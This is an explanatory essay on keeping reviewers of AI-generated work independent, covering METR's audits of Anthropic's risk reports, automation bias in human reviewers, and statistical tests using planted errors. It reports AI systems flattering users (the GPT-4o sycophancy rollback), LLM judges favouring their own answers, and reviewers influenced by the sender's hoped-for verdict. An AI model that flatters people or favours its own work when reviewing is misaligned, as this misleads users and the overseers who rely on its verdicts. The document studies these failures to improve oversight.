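### Reviewers trained to please

Developers train chat models, including those used as reviewers, partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly. If someone asks whether the argument in their own essay works, "yes" may be the answer most likely to get a good rating.

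OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had started flattering users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By its account, this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. This case involves a chat assistant, not a dedicated reviewer, but people use the same models for both.

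Mason and Anand asked four small models how confident they were in their answers, and the models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. On their measure, a wrong answer would be rated higher than a right one in roughly 64% to 72% of comparisons. A reviewer that defers to confident authors would therefore often favor wrong answers. Larger models may report their confidence more accurately, but the result is another reason to withhold the author's opinion from the reviewer at first.

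A team can give the reviewer less reason to approve by presenting the work as someone else's and not revealing which verdict the sender hopes for. It can also submit the same work twice, once with a note saying the sender thinks it is right and once with a note saying the sender thinks it is wrong. If the verdict changes to match the note, the reviewer is responding to the sender's opinion as well as the work.

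A reviewer rewarded for every fault it reports would learn to report faults whether or not they exist, and the author's team would learn to ignore its reports. Rewarding agreement between author and reviewer is also risky, because the reviewer can always agree by approving. The Gujarat bonus avoided both problems by rewarding readings that matched an independent measurement. The equivalent for an AI reviewer is training on work whose errors are known, giving equal weight to the errors it misses and the correct work it rejects.

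### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks its own models pose, so it has a large stake in the conclusions. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The report includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude is the family of models being assessed, so this review has obvious limits as a check.

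*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an outside review from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

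They had accepted the conclusion and rejected much of the argument for it. METR had done the same in May, when it reviewed another part of Anthropic's February report, on the risk of models automating research and development. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. A reader who saw only that METR "agreed" in either case would badly misjudge what it had certified.

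The October review falls short of all three kinds of independence in some respect. On the technical side, Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, so they could test its reasoning but not confirm the underlying facts from Anthropic's records. Even with this limited access, they saw examples left out of the public version that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. For a pilot review in 2025, METR was given more, including an internal critique by one of Anthropic's teams, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

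On the managerial side, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but changed none of its conclusions. If a company blocked every unfavourable review, readers could learn nothing from the favourable ones that remained. The published criticism is good evidence that Anthropic didn't use its veto that way here, but weaker evidence about whether the veto made the reviewers more cautious.

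METR relies on donations and has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free computing credits from them. The conflict in Gujarat, where auditors depended on the plants' fees, therefore applies less directly. But METR still needs Anthropic's permission to see anything private. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR's criticism of the risk report shows that these ties don't guarantee approval, but one review isn't enough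 to tell how much they matter.

METR has since obtained much better access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues had started their review under the earlier terms.

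The first results under high access came on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a companion assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this protected information that could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this because the terms allowed METR to state whether redactions affected its findings. High access let METR give a better-informed verdict, but outsiders still had to take much of it on trust.

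Anthropic's other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a more familiar conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. These ties are hard to reconcile with the rule against financial or operational dependence. Anthropic said that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source exists yet. In Gujarat, the central pool did not exist until the researchers raised the money for it.

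## Keeping human reviewers' judgement their own

A human reviewer shares no weights or training run with the model that wrote the work, but someone who reads the model's answer before examining the work, or sees another model's verdict on it, tends to adopt what they have read. Favouring suggestions from automated systems in this way is called *automation bias*. Ghanem points out that reviewers who have already seen the machine's verdict are no longer independent of it, because they become more likely to miss the errors it missed. In an experiment Ghanem cites, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

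### Double-checking in a children's hospital

People influence each other in the same way. For decades, children's hospitals around the world have had a second nurse check medicines before a patient receives them. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, studied this practice on nine wards of one hospital. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients and recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked the doses then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

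The study distinguished *independent* checks from *primed* ones, in which the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by reading out the dose. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Of these, 36 (1.0%) received an independent check and 3,296 (92.5%) received a primed one. The other 231 had an incomplete check or none.

Double-checking made no clear difference to errors where policy required it. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the data are consistent with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. A manager who counted signatures would have seen compliance of over 90%.

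The study doesn't prove that independent checks would have done better, because 36 is too small a sample. Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses when policy didn't require it, and the odds of an error on those were 29% lower. They may have taken more care over checks they chose to make, or had more time for them. The study was observational, so it can't separate these explanations.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes how primed checking becomes routine. Two registered nurses had to sign for medicines, and a primed check met that requirement when there weren't enough staff or time for an independent one. Some nurses also thought it unnecessary to recheck a familiar drug. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

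The systematic review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. For AI-generated work, the requirement takes the place of the original order.

### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what happens when the first opinion seems to come from an AI system. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table combines the study's results with the group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

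| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced group of radiologists was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions, and correct suggestions probably raised their scores.

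A smaller study with a real AI product made that comparison. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme read 60 cases alone, then read them again six weeks later with AI support. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of these cases. The median reader found 71% of those cancers when working alone and 39% with AI support.

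False alarms from the AI didn't have the same effect. Of the healthy cases that the AI had marked as suspicious, readers cleared 39% with its help and 21% without. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers concluded that readers may dismiss false alarms, so developers should focus on reducing missed cancers.

If this carries over to other kinds of review, a model's report that it found no problems may do more harm than a list of doubtful objections. But the study had few readers, and the AI was wrong in almost half the cases, far more often than a useful product would be. Readers using a more reliable system would see fewer errors but might also be less alert to them.

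### People reviewing AI-written text and code

Doctors now use language models to draft replies to patients' messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the erroneous drafts. If 80% of drafts were sound and doctors approved all of those, their approval would raise the probability that a draft was sound only from 80% to about 86%. Automation bias may not explain every miss, since doctors might also overlook some of these errors in a colleague's draft.

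Help from a second model doesn't necessarily make people better reviewers of code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews redirected the developers' attention, and the developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones. They didn't save time either.

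Someone who has spent an hour steering an agent towards a solution is closer to a co-author than a reviewer, but sometimes that same person approves the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research which found that many AI-generated pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) received no review, and that where people were involved, they were often steering the agent rather than reviewing its code independently.

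### Recording a judgement before the verdict

The most direct safeguard is to have the human reviewer record a verdict before seeing the machine's, just as AI reviewers should, as recommended earlier, record theirs before seeing the author's reasons. Ghanem cites research showing that people rely less on a machine when they must commit to an answer first.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The important distinction was whether the percentage was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct answer in 38. Without a record of the first estimates, those 38 would have looked like ordinary mistakes. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it made the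 resulting estimates less accurate.

Reviewers who form their own judgement before seeing a model's don't always reach better final answers. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see a model's opinion either before or after forming their own. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first averaged 85% on written cases, compared with 82% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine percentage points.

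The model alone scored 87%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources, so following it usually helped. A team might reasonably let such a model answer first if it only wants the best answer, but to learn when the model is wrong, it needs an opinion the model hasn't influenced. The trial didn't measure how often doctors caught the model's errors.

The trial also found that doctors' answers influenced the model. When the doctor went first, the model received the doctor's answers along with the case, with instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. The model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% of cases where the model hadn't seen any answers. To get two separate opinions, a team also has to keep the person's answer out of the model's prompt.

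### Signs that a human review has stopped working

Ghanem pairs each condition for effective human review with a measurement of whether a team meets it. The table adapts four of these pairs.

| Safeguard | What to measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement before verdict | Share of reviews with a verdict recorded first, and how often it differs from the machine's | First verdicts are missing or almost never differ |
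| Planted errors | Share of planted errors found | The share falls over time |
| Time to read | Median review time and length of the queue | Reviews take less time than a careful reading needs |
| Practice without AI | Share of planted errors found without AI help | The reviewer finds fewer than before |

The simplest warning sign is a reviewer who never overrules a model that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a model's verdicts are wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer sees 400 of them. About 20 will be wrong, and even a reviewer who caught only 30% of those would overrule the model about six times. If the reviewer has never done so, the most likely explanation is that they aren't checking. A reviewer who often overrules the model isn't necessarily doing good work either, because some of those decisions may be wrong, so a team should look up how the disputed cases turned out.

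Planted errors measure how many errors reviewers catch, and they also help keep reviewers alert. Ghanem cites research in which experts became less vigilant when automation was reliably right, and regained their vigilance when its reliability varied. Planted errors should resemble the author's real ones and arrive as part of normal work. Someone has to keep a list of them so that none reaches a customer. The next section covers how many to plant.

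A reviewer's workload limit can be calculated from the time a careful review takes. If each review takes 20 minutes and a reviewer has three hours a day, the limit is nine reviews a day. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company that set out to double the number of code changes per engineer with AI. By April 2026, total changes had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

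Over the study, the share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This pattern suggests that reviewers handled the extra work by reading less, although an approval without comment may follow a careful reading.

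The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though He and colleagues note that such figures miss many defects. They recommend setting targets for how much human review happens and how thorough it is, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

Reviewers also need to practise without AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code, which are skills reviewers need. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain it without AI help. If they can't, any release that depends on the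 research would stop until they can.

### The objection that people can't keep up

Monperrus argues that people should not check AI's work at all. A developer writes a few hundred careful lines of code a day, and a model produces as many in seconds, so human reviewers will end up approving work they haven't read. Monperrus's rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and the paper proposes that AI do the reviewing as well.

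The figures from He and colleagues support the first half of this argument. The second half faces the problem of shared errors, which Monperrus measured with Ron and Baudry in the coding-agent experiment. Mechanical checkers avoid much of that problem, but only for properties that someone has stated. AI review may not solve the workload problem either. Newman and colleagues compared developers' use of AI for review with their difficulty handling review volume, and found no support for the claim that AI removes the difficulty. These were correlations, and heavy workloads may lead people to adopt AI review.

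Ghanem replies that people don't need to approve every action. They can decide what the work is supposed to do, audit a sample of it, and keep the power to stop the system. The specification is usually much shorter than the work, and an error in the specification can pass every check of the work.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives examples of bugs that only someone who knows the field's conventions would recognise. In one, the code made aircraft maintenance due only when both flying hours and flight cycles had passed their limits, though passing either limit should have been enough. AI reviewers without a specification caught between 0% and 100% of such bugs, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. A person who knows the convention could state it in a sentence. The test used only five functions, with one bug each.

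Automation bias can affect the specification too if a model drafts it and a person merely approves it. The shop's owner could avoid this by writing down what should happen to a $50 order before reading the model's version.

Audits can also reveal a widespread problem without anyone reading everything. If a share p of the work has a fault that an audit would reveal, the chance that n random audits find at least one example is

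1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 25% of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, 45 audits give a 90% chance. These numbers hold only if the auditor recognises every failure. An auditor who recognised only one in three would need about 137 audits instead of 45 for the same 90% chance.

Ghanem also predicts, as a hypothesis to test, that at high volume, auditing a sample will catch a larger share of errors than approving every item. That would be hard to achieve. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are wrong. An auditor who carefully reads a random 100 and catches 80% of the errors in them will find about four. A rushed reviewer who looks at all 1,000 and catches only 10% of the errors will find five. The audit is still valuable because it lets the team estimate that about one change in 20 is wrong, which they could not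 learn from the rushed approvals. They can then stop the release and look for the cause.

However, a small sample will probably miss a single disastrous change. Ghanem would still require a person to approve each change that could do serious or irreversible harm, such as a change to code that controls who can log in.

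## Measuring whether the reviewer is independent

A team can measure how independent its reviewer is by giving it errors the author made and errors from elsewhere, then comparing how many of each it misses. Ghanem describes such a test but hasn't run one. But researchers have planted errors for other purposes, and their experiments show how the test should work and what can spoil it.

### Building the test set

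The author's real errors are the hardest part to collect, because someone has to establish the right answers without relying on the reviewer. The current reviewer will appear to miss nothing if the team uses errors that reviewer caught, and to miss everything if the team uses errors that customers found after release, since it passed all of those. The best source is a batch of ordinary tasks with trusted answers. The team runs the author on the batch and keeps every wrong result. An author that is wrong 20% of the time needs about 400 tasks to produce 80 errors.

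Someone other than the author then plants errors in correct work on similar tasks. The 150 errors in Song's experiment wouldn't qualify, because the model that wrote the work also planted them. Each planted error must also be a real error. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of plausible but wrong code, ran 1,957 examples to confirm that each failed as expected. Three experts who then checked the examples still edited 207 and removed six.

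The set also needs correct work on the same kinds of task, because otherwise a reviewer that rejects everything gets a perfect score. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested models that judge mathematical reasoning. They kept an unedited copy of each of 720 solutions and made four more copies with different errors. One edit deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and left a visible gap, so a judge could have rejected the solution without following the mathematics. Making a harmless edit to each correct item, such as renaming a variable, would stop a reviewer from relying on signs of editing.

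Next, the team hides who wrote each item. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that authorship labels can bias a judge for or against the work. Removing the label leaves the writing style, which a reviewer may also respond to. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replacing some words with synonyms made judges favour their own answers less. The same edits had much less effect on judges comparing other models' answers, so damage to the answers' quality doesn't explain most of the change. Leaving the style alone is better for a first test, because the reviewer will see it in normal use. Rewording is useful later, if the team wants to know why the reviewer favours certain work.

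The reviewer should then judge the items in random order, each in a fresh session, with its normal prompt, tools and settings, and give a reason for each verdict. The team should also decide in advance how to treat reviews that end without a verdict. Song first scored 14 failed calls as reviews that found nothing, then excluded them. Withholding the requirements from the lightweight reviewer improved its score by 3.0 points with the failures excluded, but by only 0.9 with them counted as zero. Reporting failures separately from the miss rate lets readers see how they were treated.

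### A worked estimate

Suppose the reviewer misses 36 of the author's 80 errors (45%) and 15 of 100 planted ones (15%). The coincident-failure ratio is 45% ÷ 15%, or 3.0. If the author is right 80% of the time and the reviewer passes 88% of correct work, an acceptance raises confidence that the work is correct from 80% to 89%. Using the miss rate on planted errors instead would give 96%.

Both miss rates come from samples, so the ratio is uncertain. The usual way to calculate an interval is to work with the ratio's logarithm, whose standard error is approximately

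√(1/36 − 1/80 + 1/15 − 1/100) = 0.268

Each set of errors contributes one divided by the number missed, minus one divided by the number tested, to the variance of the ratio's logarithm. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is 0.526 on the logarithmic scale. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^0.526, or 1.69, gives an interval from 3.0 ÷ 1.69 = 1.8 to 3.0 × 1.69 = 5.1. The reviewer clearly misses a larger share of the author's errors than of planted ones, but the test can't determine whether the true ratio is nearer two or five.

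This calculation treats every error as separate evidence. If ten of the 80 errors come from the same task, together they may provide little more evidence than one error. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found that 533 pairs of correct and buggy programs in one benchmark covered only 91 distinct requirements, and therefore calculated intervals by task. A team can do the same with a *bootstrap*. The team draws tasks at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original set, then recalculates the ratio. It repeats this a few thousand times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

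Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each type of error. The totals in the example could break down like this:

| Type of error | Author's errors missed | Planted errors missed | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips in the code | 6 of 40 | 9 of 60 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 2.6 |
| Misread requirements | 30 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 5.0 | 2.3 to 10.7 |
| All | 36 of 80 | 15 of 100 | 3.0 | 1.8 to 5.1 |

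The whole excess comes from misread requirements. This team would probably gain more from clearer requirements, or from a reviewer that reads them differently, than from a reviewer that is better at spotting slips. However, 40 errors are too few to show that the reviewer is independent on slips, because the interval includes a ratio of 2.

Detecting a smaller effect takes many more items. If p and q are the miss rates on the two kinds of error, the number needed of each kind is roughly

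7.85 × [(1 − p)/p + (1 − q)/q] ÷ (ln ratio)²

This gives an 80% chance that the 95% interval will exclude 1. The next table assumes that the reviewer misses 15% of planted errors.

| True ratio | Miss rate on author's errors | Errors needed of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 45% | 45 |
| 2.0 | 30% | 130 |
| 1.5 | 22.5% | 435 |
| 1.2 | 18% | 2,400 |

An author that is wrong 20% of the time would produce 435 errors only after completing nearly 2,200 tasks with trusted answers. Most teams can therefore detect a ratio of 2 or 3 but not one of 1.2, so a result of "no significant difference" doesn't prove independence.

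A team that only wants to track a human reviewer's miss rate needs fewer items. If the reviewer misses 15 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval is about 9% to 23%. If the reviewer misses 4 of 25, the interval is about 6% to 35%, so the team could detect only a serious decline.

### Reporting false alarms

In the example, the reviewer rejects 12 of 100 correct pieces. Suppose the team tells it to be stricter, and it now misses 30% of the author's errors but rejects 40% of correct work. The author is still right 80% of the time.

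| | Author's errors missed | Correct work rejected | Accepted work that is correct | Rejected work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45% | 12% | 89% | 53% |
| After | 30% | 40% | 89% | 30% |

The stricter reviewer misses a third fewer errors, but its acceptance is no stronger evidence that the work is correct than before, and most of the work it rejects is now correct. A report that gave only miss rates would make this look like a clear improvement.

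*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of correct work passed and the share of wrong work rejected. Here it falls from 71.5% to 65%. Jin and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejects everything scores 50%, no better than a coin toss. Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but a team may care more about one than the other, so the team should also report the two rates separately.

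Farrag measured the effect of a real change in instructions. Six models reviewed short programs in Python and Java, either giving only a verdict or also explaining and fixing any fault they found. With corrected labels, the longer instructions raised the share of correct programs rejected from 3.7% to 5.9%, while the share of buggy programs accepted fell only slightly, from 1.0% to 0.8%. In a batch of 100 programs, ten of them buggy, that means about two more false alarms and almost no additional bugs caught. The longer review did, however, provide a working fix for about nine of the ten buggy programs. Expected counts like these are probably more useful to a team than the percentages.

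### When the author's errors are simply harder

A high ratio may only mean that the author's errors are harder to find than the planted ones. A quick check is to give both sets to an unrelated reviewer. If it misses 34 of the author's 80 errors and 14 of the 100 planted ones, its ratio is also about 3.0, and difficulty is the more likely explanation.

A model that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to tell good answers to it from bad ones. This can look like bias in experiments where a model chooses between its own answer and another model's, because researchers have usually called it self-preference when the model picks its own worse answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) re-examines these experiments. It replaces the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, and measures how much more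 often the judge chooses its own than the replacement.

This control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, didn't favour its own answers on mathematics problems it had got wrong. It gave them a 33% chance of being the better answer, compared with about 38% for other models' wrong answers. Some models did favour themselves. On questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62% and other models' wrong answers about 43%. These experiments compared pairs of answers, so they don't measure how often a reviewer passes a single piece of work, but the same control works for reviewers.

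The problem is worse for strong authors, whose errors are harder to detect. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference shrank but didn't disappear when it compared how judges treated their own answers with how they treated answers only from models of similar quality. Comparing easy planted errors with a strong author's real ones would almost guarantee a high ratio.

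### The crossed design

Two models can each review their own errors and the other's to separate difficulty from an own-error effect. The table shows two possible sets of results.

| | A's errors accepted | B's errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: reviewer A | 60% | 40% |
| Case 1: reviewer B | 45% | 65% |
| Case 2: reviewer A | 60% | 40% |
| Case 2: reviewer B | 65% | 45% |

In both cases, reviewer A accepts 60% of its own errors and 40% of B's, so a test of A alone would suggest that it favours its own work. In Case 1, B also accepts more of its own errors than of A's, so each model is more lenient towards its own work. In Case 2, B also accepts more of A's errors than of its own, so A's errors are probably just harder to catch.

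The *own-error odds ratio* puts a number on this. An acceptance rate of 60% corresponds to odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The odds for the other rates in Case 1 are 1.86 for 65%, 0.67 for 40% and 0.82 for 45%. The ratio is the square root of the odds for the models' own errors multiplied together, divided by the odds for the other's errors multiplied together:

√[(1.5 × 1.86) ÷ (0.67 × 0.82)] ≈ 2.3

The odds that a model accepts an error are therefore about 2.3 times as high in Case 1 if the error is its own, and 1.0 times as high in Case 2. Each model's errors appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, and so does each reviewer, so general differences in how hard the errors are to catch and how lenient the reviewers are cancel out.

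With 100 errors from each model, the 95% interval for the ratio of 2.3 is about 1.5 to 3.4. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is ½√Σ(1/a + 1/r), where the sum is over the four cells and a and r are the numbers of errors accepted and rejected in each cell. This formula treats the cells as separate samples, although both reviewers judge the same errors, so a bootstrap that keeps the two verdicts on each error together is more accurate.

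With more than two models, a regression can serve the same purpose, as it did for the own-error effects that Jin and colleagues found in medical images. Adding correct work to the crossed test also shows whether a model is lenient only towards its own errors or accepts all its own work more readily.

The same subtraction works for scores. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests to AI agents, takes the gap between the score a judge gives itself and the scores it gives others, then subtracts the same gap in the other judges' scores. GPT-5.6-sol ranked GPT-5.6-luna, from the same developer, second of nine models, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. The comparison can't distinguish family bias from a genuine disagreement about quality. A test based on known errors avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the judges to decide what is good.

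How often a model ranks its own answer first is a poor measure of its bias toward itself, because it also depends on how good the model's answers are. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Qwen 3.5 122B inflated its own scores more than every other judge but one, yet it ranked its own answer first only 30.2% of the time because its answers were too weak.

An own-error odds ratio near 1 doesn't prove that the two models are independent. If A and B learned the same mistake from the same teacher, both will accept it whichever model makes it, and it will look like an error that is hard to detect. Adding a human reviewer or a model with different training can reveal some of these shared errors. For choosing a reviewer, the individual acceptance rates matter more than the odds ratio. In Case 1, A accepts 60% of its own errors and B accepts 45% of them, so B is the better check on A's work if its false-alarm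 rate is no higher.

### Planted errors unlike real ones

The choice of planted errors can change the result completely. The next table shows how often three judges accepted the solutions in Taşaltı and colleagues' study. The solutions were originally correct, and a program made all the edits.

| What the edit changed | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 98% | 90% |
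| One number midway through the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| The final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The final answer, everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the reasoning made no measurable difference to any judge. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most solutions with a wrong final answer, but they accepted more of them when the wrong number also appeared throughout the reasoning. They seem to have checked mainly whether the answer agreed with the reasoning, and much less whether the reasoning was right.

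Suppose V4-Flash missed 45% of some author's errors. Its coincident-failure ratio would be 2.5 if the baseline were planted errors in the final answer, but about 0.5 if the baseline were planted errors in the reasoning. The same reviewer would appear heavily correlated with the author in the first case and better than independent in the second. Taşaltı and colleagues also didn't check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps, so some of the edits may have been harmless slips that a reasonable judge could let pass.

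Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a score for detecting AI errors depends on both the detector and the benchmark. They distinguish errors that models made naturally, errors that researchers provoked and errors that researchers constructed. The types of error also vary with the tasks. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), 72% of models' failures on an artificial set of coding tasks were *assertion errors*, where a test finds that a result is wrong. On code from real projects, models more often used an attribute that an object didn't have or the wrong type of data. A reviewer tested only on assertion errors might do much better or worse on these other errors.

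A team can check how well its planted errors cover the author's real ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) did this for multiplication. The researchers took 100 solutions with real errors, cut each one off just before the first wrong step, and generated 10,000 planted errors at that point. The planted errors included the real one in nearly every case, but training on planted errors still failed to teach models to correct themselves. Planted errors can therefore closely resemble real ones without fully substituting for them.

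Few teams will generate 10,000 errors at each step. An easier check is to mix 20 planted errors with 20 real ones and ask someone who knows the work to sort them. If that person can easily tell them apart, the planted ones need to be more realistic.

### Credit for the wrong finding

A reviewer can reject wrong work for a reason unrelated to the error. If it rejects 12% of correct work, it will probably reject some wrong work for similarly mistaken reasons. The rejection still stops the wrong work, but the author may then change something that was right and leave the error in place. The report should therefore give both the share of wrong work rejected and the share rejected for the right reason.

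*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's ability to judge whether a solution is correct can differ a lot from its ability to identify the flaw. On hard science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying what was wrong. The best model named the right flaw in 69% of flawed solutions. In a harder test, models examined arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model found the problem in 40% of cases, compared with 26% for human experts. Low agreement between experts suggests that some of these cases were ambiguous.

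A person or program has to decide whether the reviewer's finding matches the known error. Song's program could give credit for identifying the right line, whatever the reviewer said about it. Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model to judge matches, and acknowledged that it might favour certain styles of description. Strict matching rules can be unfair too. Belikova and Rykov show that the same detector output can score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the answer key marks the wrong characters, words, names or sentences.

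Farrag tested the matching models before relying on them. The models first had to tell genuine explanations from ones written for other tasks. Farrag then gave them 30 genuine explanations and 30 decoys that blamed an unchanged line in the same program, and the models classified all 60 correctly. A team can do this in an afternoon, and should also have a person check some of the matches from the real test.

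### Incomplete answer keys and leaked items

If the answer key misses an error, a reviewer that catches it is scored as raising a false alarm. Farrag repeated an earlier study that had reported very high false alarm rates, and found that one benchmark's checking code defined its tests but never ran them. Under the original scoring, Farrag's reviewers rejected 20.3% of the programs labeled correct. After Farrag removed duplicates and corrected the labels, they rejected 5.9%. A first audit with stronger tests had still labeled 79 defective programs correct. In one case, the trusted reference program had the same defect as the program being tested.

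Open-ended reviews are harder to score, because nobody can list every valid comment in advance. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) therefore reports how many known faults a code reviewer found, but not what share of its comments were right. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) followed up 20 complaints about code that had passed all its hidden tests. Two led to an input on which the code and the reference solution gave different outputs, nine led to inputs on which the outputs matched, and nine gave no usable input. A difference in output doesn't prove that the code broke its specification, since the reference could be wrong. A team can have an expert judge a random sample of the findings that match no known fault, and use the result to correct its estimate of false alarms.

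Leaks cause a different measurement error. If the planted errors come from a public benchmark that the reviewer saw in training, the reviewer will catch more of them than it otherwise would. Its miss rate on the author's private errors stays the same, so the ratio of that rate to its miss rate on planted errors rises, and the reviewer looks less independent than it is. Taşaltı and colleagues note that problems from one well-known competition reach public collections within days. They used a Turkish olympiad held on 16 May 2026, after the release of every model they tested.

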